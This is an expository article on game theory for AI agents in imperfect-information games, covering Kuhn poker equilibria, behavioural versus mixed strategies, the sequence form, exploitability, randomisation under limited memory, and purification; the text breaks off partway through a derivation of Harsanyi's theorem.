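# How AI agents represent learned strategies in adversarial games with hidden information

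## What is a strategy in a game with hidden information?

In a game with hidden information, a player has to act without knowing everything that bears on the outcome. In poker, the usual example, players see their own cards but not their opponents'. In the board game Stratego, each player sets up forty pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. Rock-paper-scissors also counts, because each player chooses before seeing the other's choice. Game theorists call these "games of imperfect information", in contrast to chess and Go, where both players see the whole position.

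An agent that plays a game with hidden information must store its strategy in some form, such as a table of numbers or the weights of a neural network. A good strategy in these games usually consists of probabilities, such as a one-in-three chance of bluffing with one hand and an even chance of calling with another. Game theorists have worked out several choices for what to assign these probabilities to. The resulting representations lead to the same play under a mild condition but differ enormously in size. The theory is simplest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses.

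### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn made poker small enough that he could work out every optimal strategy. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. Player 1 then checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check, and the higher card wins the other player's chip. Player 2 can instead bet, and player 1 must then fold or call. There are six possible deals and five ways the betting can go, which makes thirty possible hands.

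An *information state* is everything a player has observed and done so far. Situations that look the same to the player share one information state. For example, when player 1 holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet, player 2 may hold the jack or the king. Player 1 cannot tell which, so both cases form one information state and player 1 must treat them alike. Player 1 decides at six information states, one for each card at the opening and one for each card after a check and a bet. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet, which makes twelve in the whole game.

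### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A *pure strategy* fixes one action for every information state. With two actions at each of six information states, each player in Kuhn poker has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. (Kuhn himself counted 27 for player 1, because he merged plans that differ only in how player 1 would continue after a check that the plan never makes.)

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one complete plan before play begins and follows it to the end. A *behavioural strategy* gives action probabilities at each information state, and the player draws a new action at each decision. Player 1 needs 64 probabilities to write down a mixed strategy but only six for a behavioural one: the probability of betting with each card, and of calling with each card after a check.

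Machine-learning researchers usually call a strategy a *policy*. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a map from information states to distributions over actions, which is the same as a behavioural strategy. A neural network that maps the player's observations to action probabilities is a policy in this sense.

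Kuhn proved in 1953 that moving from 64 numbers to six loses nothing, provided the player has *perfect recall*, meaning that it never forgets what it observed or did. Every mixed strategy then has a behavioural counterpart that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whatever the opponent does, and every behavioural strategy has a mixed counterpart. To convert a mixed strategy, we look at the plans whose earlier choices allow play to reach a given information state. The behavioural probability of calling there is the share of those plans' total weight that belongs to plans choosing "call". In the other direction, the weight of a complete plan is the product of the probabilities of all the actions it contains.

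Kuhn's own list of optimal mixed strategies contains a good illustration. In one of them, player 1 draws among three plans:

- with probability 1/3, check every card and call a later bet only with the king
- with probability 1/2, bet the king, check the other two and call only with the queen
- with probability 1/6, bet the jack, check the other two and call only with the king

Another strategy on the list has different plans and weights:

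- with probability 1/2, check every card and call a later bet only with the king
- with probability 1/3, bet the king, check the other two and call only with the queen
- with probability 1/6, bet both the jack and the king, check the queen and call with it

These are different distributions over plans, but under each of them player 1 bets the jack one time in six, bets the king half the time and calls with the queen half the time. Since player 1 holds only one card per hand, no opponent could tell them apart. Kuhn found that player 1's optimal mixed strategies form a five-dimensional set, but that a single parameter is enough to describe them in behavioural terms.

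Kuhn's theorem depends on perfect recall. Suppose a player must pick left or right twice and has forgotten the first pick by the time of the second. A mixed strategy can choose "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability, so that the picks always match but the opponent cannot predict which pair is coming. No behavioural strategy can do this, because the second pick is drawn independently of the first. An agent whose policy takes its complete history as input has perfect recall, but if its designers shorten that history to save memory, the theorem no longer applies.

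### Best responses and equilibrium

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent strategy. Because the opponent's strategy is fixed, it is part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards, and the player faces an ordinary single-player problem. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that at least one best response is therefore always deterministic, even when the opponent's strategy is random.

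In most contests nobody knows the opponent's strategy in advance, so a natural aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Player 1 can secure the largest worst-case payoff, max over x of min over y of u(x, y). Player 2 can hold player 1 down to min over y of max over x of u(x, y). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these are the same number:

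max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

This is the *minimax theorem*, and v is the *value of the game*. A player with an optimal strategy could announce its probabilities to the opponent beforehand and still be sure of the value, as long as the individual draws stay secret.

The other central notion, the *Nash equilibrium*, comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In two-player zero-sum games, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each has the best possible worst case. To see why equilibrium strategies have this property, suppose another strategy had a better worst case than player 1's equilibrium strategy. It would also earn more against player 2's equilibrium strategy, so player 1's strategy would not be a best response. It follows from the equivalence that any equilibrium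 strategy for one seat forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and that a player who uses equilibrium strategies and alternates between the seats cannot lose on average against anyone.

This protection goes away when there are more players or when their interests are partly shared. Schmid's example is two drivers who meet at a crossroads. "I stop, you go" and "you stop, I go" are both equilibria, but if each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and crash.

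Here are the equilibrium strategies of Kuhn poker, with one cell for each of the twelve information states. The number a can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | Player 1, opening | Player 1, facing a bet after checking | Player 2, after a check | Player 2, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability a | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | check | call with probability a + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
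| King | bet with probability 3a | call | bet | call |

Some of the entries are common sense. Nobody gains by folding the king or calling with the jack. Player 1 checks the queen because player 2 would answer a bet by folding the jack and calling with the king, but might bluff with the jack after a check. Some probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 because an opponent could exploit a predictable player. Player 2 has exactly one equilibrium strategy, while player 1 has a family of them, ranging from a = 0, where player 1 never opens with a bet, to a = 1/3, where player 1 bets every king and a third of the jacks. Both mixed strategies from Kuhn's list correspond to a = 1/6.

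The value of the game to player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand. With a = 0, player 1's average results over the six deals, with player 1's card named first, are −1 for jack against queen, −1 for jack against king, +2/3 for queen against jack, −4/3 for queen against king, +4/3 for king against jack and +1 for king against queen. These add up to −1/3, and the six deals are equally likely, so the average is −1/18. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage came from player 1 having to act first.

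### Exploitability

An agent trained on a large game almost never reaches an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. *Exploitability* is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who plays a best response to it:

exploitability of x = v − min_y′ u(x, y′)

exploitability of y = max_x′ u(x′, y) − v

Both are zero exactly when x and y form a Nash equilibrium. When one agent supplies a strategy for each seat, the two can be added, and v cancels:

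max_x′ u(x′, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′)

This total is called NashConv. Some authors, including Schmid and Rudolph and colleagues, average over the two seats and call the result, which is half of NashConv, exploitability. Published figures for the same agent can therefore differ by a factor of two.

For example, suppose player 1 follows the equilibrium with a = 1/3 but never bluffs with the jack. Against the equilibrium player 2, player 1 still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. But player 1 now bets only with the king, so an opponent who notices can fold the queen to every bet. With the king against the queen, player 1 then wins one chip instead of an average of 4/3, and player 1's overall loss doubles to 1/9 of a chip per hand. The strategy's exploitability is the difference between the two losses, 1/18.

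The example also shows that an equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it but does not necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes. Player 2 played the equilibrium strategy against an opponent whose strategy was flawed, and gained nothing extra from the flaw.

Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong strategies from weak ones. In Schmid's chess example, a strong program that one clever line of play can beat is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. However, Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, strategies with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. Exploitability is also hard to compute, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. In games too large for that, researchers train an opponent to approximate the best response, and its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

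### The sequence form

Behavioural strategies are compact but awkward to optimise, because the expected payoff contains products of a player's own probabilities. For example, the probability that Player 1 checks with the queen and then calls is the probability of checking multiplied by the probability of calling. These products have more factors in longer games. The matrix of all pure strategies avoids these products, since the payoff is linear in the weights of a mixed strategy, but the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information states.

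As a remedy, von Stengel (1996) proposed a change of variables, which he named the *sequence form*, in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*. A sequence lists a player's own actions along one line of play and the information states at which the player took them. With the queen, player 1 has four sequences: check, bet, check then fold, and check then call. The three cards give twelve sequences, and the empty sequence, before player 1 acts, brings the total to thirteen. Player 2 also has thirteen.

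Each sequence has a *realisation probability*, the product of the player's own action probabilities along it. The deal and the opponent's choices do not enter. For player 1's queen the numbers must satisfy

x(empty) = 1

x(check) + x(bet) = x(empty)

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

and the same goes for the jack and the king. Whatever probability flows into an information state has to flow out again through the actions. Any non-negative numbers that meet these linear constraints describe a strategy, called a realisation plan.

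The payoff is now a sum with one term for each of the thirty possible hands. Suppose player 1 holds the king, player 2 holds the jack, and the betting goes check, bet, call. The term for that hand is the product of four numbers: the chance of the deal (1/6), the chips player 1 wins (2), player 1's realisation probability for checking and then calling with the king, and player 2's for betting the jack after a check. If a matrix A collects the chances and the chips, the whole payoff is xᵀAy for realisation plans x and y. This payoff is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each player's plan when the other's is fixed, so standard linear programming can find an equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent, the average of two realisation plans also earns the average of their payoffs, which is generally not true of the average of two sets of behavioural probabilities.

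In Kuhn poker, the matrix shrinks from 64 by 64 to 13 by 13. The saving grows quickly in bigger games, because each additional information state with two actions doubles the number of pure strategies but adds only two sequences. Perfect recall is again essential, because it ensures that exactly one sequence of the player's own actions leads to each information state.

An action's probability can be recovered from a realisation plan by dividing the probability of the sequence that ends with the action by the probability of the sequence leading up to it. This fails when the earlier sequence has probability zero. In the equilibrium with a = 1/3, player 1 always bets the king, so x(check) for the king is zero. This does not affect the equilibrium, but the plan does not specify what a player who nevertheless checked a king should do next.

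Even with linear growth, a strategy can become too large to store. Schmid counts about 3 × 10¹⁴ information states in limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, and about 6 × 10¹⁶¹ in the no-limit version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The no-limit game has too many to store a separate entry for each one in any format.

### Why the other cards matter

In chess, the value of a move depends only on the position and on how both sides play from there. When information is hidden, the value can also depend on how the position arose, and Kuhn poker is small enough to show exactly how this happens.

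Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Player 1 has either the jack or the king, which were equally likely before the bet. If player 1 bets the jack with probability p and the king with probability q, the chance that the bet is a bluff is p/(p + q). Folding costs player 2 one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of 2(p − q)/(p + q). Calling is therefore better when 3p > q, and folding is better when 3p < q.

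Because no decisions remain after player 2 calls or folds, the difference comes entirely from what player 1 would have done with each of the two cards, including the one player 1 does not hold. Even if player 1 has the king, how often player 1 would bet with the jack determines whether player 2 should call.

This dependence affects player 1 too. When player 1 stopped bluffing with the jack, it won less with the king, because an alert opponent stopped calling its bets. If the opponent adapts, player 1 cannot work out how to play the king without also deciding how to play the jack, whereas it could treat the two cards separately against a fixed opponent. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) give this as the basic reason why games with hidden information are harder for AI than chess or Go: the value of a decision depends on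 the policies that players used, and would have used in other circumstances, up to that point.

The difference also affects computation. In chess, a program can find a best response by working backwards from the end of the game. Under imperfect information, as Schmid explains, it must first work forwards to compute *reach probabilities*, the probabilities that play arrives at each situation. For a best response, these include the probabilities of the deal and the opponent's earlier choices but not of the player's own choices, which the program is still working out. The program then works backwards, using the reach probabilities to weight the situations that share an information state. For the same reason, the later part of a hand is not a well-defined game on its own without specified probabilities for each player's possible hidden cards. A program can track a probability for each of the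 1,326 two-card hands a player can hold in Texas hold'em, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, according to Sokota and colleagues.

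## When must an optimal strategy randomise?

In the Kuhn poker equilibrium with a = 0, only three of the twelve information states require a random choice. Player 1 randomises with the queen when facing a bet. Player 2 randomises with the jack after a check and with the queen when facing a bet. A fixed action is optimal at the other nine, so hidden information does not by itself force a player to randomise everywhere. Whether a player must randomise depends on how the opponent can respond and how much the player remembers.

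### When a fixed plan is enough

Against a fixed opponent, a player with perfect recall always has a deterministic best response, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of its pure strategies' payoffs and so cannot exceed the largest of them. If a mixture is a best response, all the pure strategies in it must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from a worse one to a better one. This *indifference* property is the main tool for calculating equilibria by hand.

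In chess and other turn-based games of perfect information, an optimal strategy can be a fixed plan, even against an opponent who adapts. At the last move, the player to move picks the action with the best outcome, which determines the position's value. The player who moves before that can then compare the resulting positions and pick the best, and so on back to the start. Randomising would not help at any step, because the opponent sees each move before replying. Schmid contrasts ordinary chess with a variant in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces on certain squares and another in which both players move at the same time. Optimal strategies still exist in both, but they may have to be random.

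### Matching pennies with a bonus for tails

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wants the sides to match. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a version that pays double for matching tails. Player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
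|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 0 | 2 |

If player 1 had to show first, player 2 would show the other side and pay nothing. If player 2 had to show first, player 1 would match, so player 2 would choose heads and pay 1 instead of 2. Both are games of perfect information, and neither player gains by randomising. When the players choose in secret, the value of the game lies between 0 and 1, and they can reach it only by randomising.

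Let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads. Player 1 earns x on average if player 2 shows heads, and 2(1 − x) if player 2 shows tails. As x increases, the first amount goes up and the second goes down, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal:

x = 2(1 − x), so x = 2/3

Player 1 then earns 2/3 whatever player 2 does. Let y be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1 earns y by showing heads and 2(1 − y) by showing tails. Player 2 wants to minimise the larger of these, and again does so by making them equal. This gives y = 2/3 and limits player 1 to 2/3. Since player 1 can guarantee 2/3 and player 2 can prevent anything more, the value of the game is 2/3. The game has no other equilibrium.

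The exploitability of any other strategy for player 1 follows directly:

| Probability of heads | Payoff if player 2 shows heads | Payoff if player 2 shows tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

If player 1 tosses a fair coin, player 2 can always show heads and pay 1/2 on average, which is 1/6 less than the value of the game. If player 1 always shows heads, player 2 can show tails and pay nothing.

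However, none of this gives player 1 a reason to randomise against the equilibrium player 2. If player 2 shows heads two times in three, player 1 earns 2/3 with any strategy, including always heads. Always showing heads is a problem only because player 2 could respond to it. Kubicek and colleagues use the game to illustrate the danger for a program that treats the opponent's strategy as fixed. If the program estimates that player 2 shows heads with probability 2/3, it has no basis for choosing among its own strategies. If the estimate is slightly higher, it should always show heads, and if slightly lower, always tails. Two players who keep switching to deterministic best responses cycle between heads and tails.

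Surprisingly, if the prize for matching tails rises from 2 to 100, player 1 shows tails less often in equilibrium. Player 1's condition becomes x = 100(1 − x), so player 1 now shows heads 100 times in 101. This happens because a small chance of losing 100 is enough to deter player 2 from showing tails.

The probabilities in Kuhn poker come from the same kind of balance. Player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack, which is exactly the ratio at which player 2, holding the queen, gains nothing by calling rather than folding. Player 2 in turn calls with the queen one time in three, which makes player 1 indifferent about bluffing with the jack. Checking the jack costs player 1 one chip. Betting it loses two chips against the king, while against the queen it wins one chip if player 2 folds and loses two if player 2 calls. If player 2 calls with probability c, the average result of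 the bluff is

½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − c) − 2c] = −1 + (1 − 3c)/2

which equals −1 when c = 1/3. The hidden cards already supply some unpredictability, since even a player with a fixed action for each card looks random to an opponent who cannot see the card. With only three cards in Kuhn poker, this is not enough.

A game can also require only one of the players to randomise. In ordinary matching pennies, the loser pays the winner one chip. If player 1 can also sit out for a payoff of zero, the value of the game is zero, and player 1 can secure it by always sitting out. Player 2 still has to show heads exactly half the time, because player 1 could otherwise play and profit from the bias. In general, a player has to randomise exactly when no pure strategy guarantees the value of the game.

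### How much randomness is enough

A player who has to randomise rarely needs every available pure strategy. The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. Shapley and Snow proved in 1950 that in a zero-sum matrix game, each player has an optimal strategy whose support is no larger than the smaller dimension of the matrix. A player with a thousand pure strategies therefore needs at most two of them against an opponent who has only two.

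If the opponent has n plans, some optimal strategy mixes at most n plans. This follows from linear programming. We can add a constant to all the payoffs to make the value v positive. An optimal strategy then maximises v subject to n + 1 equations. For each of the opponent's plans, one equation requires the mixture to earn v plus a non-negative surplus, and the last equation requires the probabilities to add up to 1. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than equations. One of the non-zero unknowns is v, so at most n of the probabilities are non-zero. The bound cannot be lower in general, because the only optimal strategy in rock-paper-scissors uses all three options.

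A player sometimes needs fewer plans than the size of the payoff matrix suggests. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, prove that a player needs no more than k + 1 plans if the matrix has rank k, meaning that only k of its rows are linearly independent. This bound is also useful for games with several moves, where the matrix has exponentially many rows and columns and Shapley and Snow's bound is therefore weak. Koller and Megiddo, cited by Lipton and colleagues, proved that the players in such games have equilibrium strategies that each mix no more plans than there are ways for the game to end.

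A mixed strategy can use so few plans because it affects play only through the realisation probabilities of the sequence form. A player can drop plans from the mixture and reweight the others, as long as these probabilities stay the same. Kuhn poker can end in thirty ways, so thirty of the 64 plans are enough. Player 1 needs even fewer, because the player's thirteen realisation probabilities satisfy seven equations, which leaves six free numbers. The possible realisation plans therefore form a six-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are the pure strategies. Any point in such a solid is a mixture of at most seven corners, so player 1 never needs more than seven plans. The two strategies quoted earlier from Kuhn's list use only three each.

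Much smaller supports are possible if the player accepts a result slightly below the optimum. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, consider strategies that choose uniformly from a list of k plans, where the same plan may appear more than once. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c pure strategies. They prove that a suitable list guarantees at least v − ε as soon as

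k > ln(c) / (2ε²)

The proof starts by drawing k plans independently at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one of the opponent's pure strategies, the plans' average payoff is the mean of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at least v. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average falls short of v by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). The opponent has c pure strategies, so the expected number of shortfalls is at most c·e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1 for the stated k. The number of shortfalls is a whole number, so some list of k plans must have none. Choosing uniformly at random from such a list is within ε of optimal against every pure strategy, and therefore against every mixed one.

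In the modified matching pennies game, a list with one heads and one tails gives the fair coin, which has an exploitability of 1/6. A list with two heads and one tails gives the exact equilibrium. The theorem is more useful in large games. An opponent with 1,000 information states and two actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pure strategies, or about 10³⁰¹, but a list of about 35,000 plans is enough to come within a tenth of the payoff range. The number of plans needed grows linearly with the number of the opponent's information states, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. In no-limit hold'em, which has 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information states, even linear growth makes the list impossibly long.

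Althöfer discovered the theorem independently, and according to *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* (2013) he also showed that the logarithm cannot be improved. The dependence on ε is also close to the best possible, since *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* constructs zero-sum games in which every nearly optimal strategy needs a support of the same order, up to a constant factor. Lipton and colleagues extended the sampling argument to two-player games that are not zero-sum. If each player has n pure strategies, each needs a list of only 12 ln(n)/ε² plans to form a pair of strategies from which neither can gain more than ε by deviating. They were interested in strategies with short lists partly because players may find complicated ones hard to learn or carry out.

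These theorems count whole plans, whereas a behavioural policy randomises over the actions at each information state. In no-limit hold'em, a player may have up to 20,000 actions, most of them bets of slightly different sizes. *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik, 2014) proves that the number of actions a player needs depends on how much is hidden, however many bet sizes the rules allow. Before the shared cards appear, there are 169 strategically different hands, so the two-player game has an equilibrium that uses at most 2 × 169 = 338 actions at any information state in the first betting round. If equivalent hands are not grouped, the general bound is 2 × 1,326 = 2,652.

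The proof starts from an equilibrium and adjusts one publicly visible situation at a time. Each bet size gets a multiplier, which scales the probability of that bet equally for every hand the player might hold. The relative likelihoods of the player's hands after the bet stay the same, so the later parts of the strategy remain optimal. The multipliers must satisfy one equation for each of the player's hands, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and one for each of the opponent's hands, so that the value of reaching the situation doesn't change. Setting every multiplier to 1 satisfies all the equations, so there is also a solution with no more non-zero multipliers than equations. The player can drop every bet size whose multiplier is zero, so the number of bet sizes needed is at most the number of equations. This bound is not always tight. If each player has only one possible hand,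 nothing is hidden and one action is enough, but the bound is two.

### Randomising without an opponent

So far, players have randomised because an opponent could respond. A player who forgets may need to randomise even without an opponent. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example.

A driver plans a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. Missing both means a night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one, it will be impossible to remember whether there was an earlier one. Both intersections therefore belong to one information state.

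With a deterministic strategy, the driver either exits at the first intersection and gets 0 or drives past both and gets 1. But suppose the driver exits with probability p at each intersection, with a fresh draw each time. The probability of getting home is (1 − p)p and the probability of ending up at the motel is (1 − p)², so the expected payoff is

4(1 − p)p + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

The driver earns 1.25 on average by flipping a fair coin. The maximum is at p = 1/3, where the driver gets home two times in nine and earns 4/3 on average.

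Kuhn's theorem also fails for the driver. With a single information state, the only pure strategies are "exit" and "continue", but to get home the driver has to continue once and then exit. A mixed strategy chooses between the two at the bar and sticks with the result, so it never gets the driver home and earns at most 1. A behavioural strategy can do better because it makes a new draw each time the information state comes up. In the earlier example of a forgetful player who has to pick the same side twice, the theorem failed in the other direction, because a mixed strategy could do something that no behavioural strategy could. According to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), the converse of the theorem also holds, so without perfect recall there is always some mixed strategy with no behavioural equivalent.

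Piccione and Rubinstein call it *absentmindedness* when the same information state can come up twice in one run of play. They also prove a 1957 result by Isbell that without absentmindedness, a lone decision maker never gains by randomising, even if other kinds of forgetting occur. Each information state then comes up at most once, so the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities there. The decision maker can go through the information states one by one and move all the probability to the best action without lowering the expected payoff. With absentmindedness, the expected payoff can include products such as (1 − p)p, where p is the probability of an action, and these can be largest when p is strictly between 0 and 1. Any problem with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomising strictly better, by rewarding only an outcome that requires two different actions at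 the same information state.

A further puzzle arises when the driver reaches an intersection. Under the optimal plan, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so it seems reasonable to assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Given this belief, the exit probability that maximises the expected payoff is 2/3 instead of 1/3. The only exit probability the driver would not revise in this way is 5/9, which has an expected payoff of just 32/27, or about 1.19, when calculated from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent.

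Whether the driver has reason to deviate depends largely on what the driver can change at the intersection. If the driver takes the exit probability at the other intersection as given, exiting and continuing both have an expected value of 8/5 under the original plan, so deviating gains nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein did not settle on one resolution, but they regarded committing to the plan with p = 1/3 as the obvious norm. This is also the natural standard for a trained agent whose policy stays fixed during play, because its average result depends on the one policy it uses at both intersections.

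### Agents with limited memory

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that AI developers often have good reasons to make agents forget. The first superhuman programs for no-limit hold'em computed strategies for simplified versions of the game, which left out less important details of the past so that more capacity remained for describing the present. Privacy rules may forbid an assistant to keep information about its user. A team whose members cannot communicate is also equivalent to a single player who forgets, since one member has to act without knowing what another has seen.

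In games against an opponent, forgetting can leave no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before kicking. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper guesses the wrong side. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper goes there. If she chooses evenly both times, her choices fail to match half the time, and against a goalkeeper who dives evenly she would do better to always pick the same side. So no pair of behavioural strategies is an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist in mixed strategies, where a single coin toss settles both choices, but this amounts to giving the shooter a form of memory.

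The loss of equilibrium also affects how hard strategies are to compute. With perfect recall, an algorithm can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Tewolde and colleagues prove that under imperfect recall, even deciding whether a close approximation to an equilibrium exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. This is also true in zero-sum games where only one player forgets.

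In reinforcement learning, the simplest forgetful agent has a *memoryless* policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan pointed out in 1994 that when observations don't reveal the full state of the environment, the best random memoryless policy can be far better than the best deterministic one. For example, an agent might have to press two buttons in alternation while always seeing the same observation. A correct press earns 1, and a wrong press loses 1 and leaves the same button due. An agent that always presses the left button is correct at most once and then loses 1 at every step, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average. With a single bit of memory, the agent could alternate and earn 1 at every step, so randomness helps here only because the agent has no memory.

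Neural networks with limited input or internal memory fall between this case and perfect recall. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, studied strategies for finite-memory machines and found that Kuhn's theorem depends on players having unlimited memory. A finite-memory machine can randomise its initial memory state, its actions or its memory updates, but these options are not interchangeable in general. It can therefore matter whether a game-playing agent makes a random draw at the start and remembers the result or draws anew at every move.

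If a network's input contains only the last few moves, situations with different earlier histories can share one input. If the same input can also occur twice in one game, the agent is in the position of the absent-minded driver, and randomising may help even against a fixed opponent. Adding a move counter prevents any input from recurring within a game, so by Isbell's result the agent again has a deterministic best response, even though it still forgets earlier moves. But the counter does not restore Kuhn's theorem. The shooter in the penalty shoot-out already knows whether she is making her first or second choice, but she also needs to remember the result of the first when she makes the second.

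## Can a deterministic policy do the work of a random one?

A deterministic policy protects a player as well as a random one if its actions are equally hard to predict, because the opponent sees only the actions and not how the player chose them. The policy can make its actions hard to predict by basing them on private information that comes with the game or on a secret number that the agent draws for itself. Whether this works depends on what the opponent knows and can compute.

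### Kuhn poker with marked cards

Suppose each player in Kuhn poker receives, along with the card, a private mark that is red, green or blue with equal probability. The mark has no effect on who wins and is independent of the cards and the other player's mark. In the equilibrium with a = 0, player 2 bets the jack after a check one time in three. Player 2 can now bet the jack only if the mark is red. Player 1 cannot see the mark and so faces the same bluffing rate as before.

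The other two random choices in this equilibrium also have probability 1/3. Player 2 can call a bet with the queen when the mark is red, and player 1 can do the same after checking. Both players then follow deterministic policies, the randomness comes from the deal, and neither player can gain by deviating. The marks triple the number of information states, from 12 to 36. Game theorists call this *purification*. Poker programmers use the same word for rounding, which deletes unlikely actions from a finished policy without adding hidden information to replace them.

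There must be enough marks to produce the right probabilities. With a = 1/6, player 1 bets the jack one time in six, which would take six equally likely colours. A player who makes two random choices in the same hand needs more colours. If the choices are independent and each has probability 1/3, nine equally likely colours are enough but three are not.

The marks must also stay hidden. If player 1 can see player 2's mark, player 1 can fold the queen to any bet when the mark is not red, because player 2 then bets only with the king. Player 1 can also bluff with the jack when the mark is not red, because player 2 then folds the queen. Player 1's average result rises from −1/18 to +1/6 of a chip per hand, so player 2's strategy has an exploitability of 2/9.

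### When private signals are enough

*On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games* (Hosoya and Yu, 2021) reviews the general conditions for exact purification given by Radner and Rosenthal (1982) and Milgrom and Weber (1985). Each player has finitely many actions and receives a private signal. The signals must be *diffuse*, meaning that no single value has positive probability, and suitably independent of each other. Under these conditions, every mixed strategy has a pure strategy that gives the same expected payoffs, whatever the other players do.

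A diffuse signal works like a mark with infinitely many colours. A player who receives a random number between 0 and 1 can assign a portion of that range, of any size, to each action. Because the players' signals are independent, the opponent cannot use their own signal to infer which portion the player's number falls in. The cards in Kuhn poker are not independent, since a player with the queen knows that the opponent does not have it, but the method still works as long as the marks are independent of the cards and of each other.

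Robert Aumann and four co-authors showed in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) that independence is unnecessary if the player accepts a small error. Their condition, as Hosoya and Yu state it, is that the player's signal remains diffuse even to someone who knows all the other players' signals. Under this condition, the player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that changes the expected payoffs by less than any permitted error, however small, whatever the other players do.

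For example, suppose the mark is a number between 0 and 1, and the opponent knows only that it lies in some interval of length 0.1 or more, with all values in the interval equally likely. The rule "bluff if the mark is below 1/3" would fail, because the opponent would usually know which side of 1/3 the mark is on. But the player can divide the range into a thousand equal slices and bluff whenever the mark falls in the first third of a slice. Whichever interval the opponent knows, the chance of a bluff is then within 0.3 percentage points of 1/3. Thinner slices make the error smaller, but no slicing would help if the opponent knew the mark exactly.

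Exact purification can fail when a player chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as every bet size between a minimum and a maximum. Khan and Zhang proved in 2014 that guaranteeing it in such games requires a "saturated" space of signals. Hosoya and Yu note that the signal spaces in most applied work, including the ordinary real numbers, are not saturated. They prove that approximate purification still works, and that the resulting pure strategy needs only finitely many of the available actions.

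### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, placed the private information in the payoffs. In the modified matching pennies game from the previous section, suppose each player gets a bonus of εs for showing heads. Here ε is a small constant and s is a private number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, separately for each player. If player 2 shows heads with probability y, player 1 earns y + εs from heads and 2(1 − y) from tails. Heads is better when

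s > (2 − 3y)/ε

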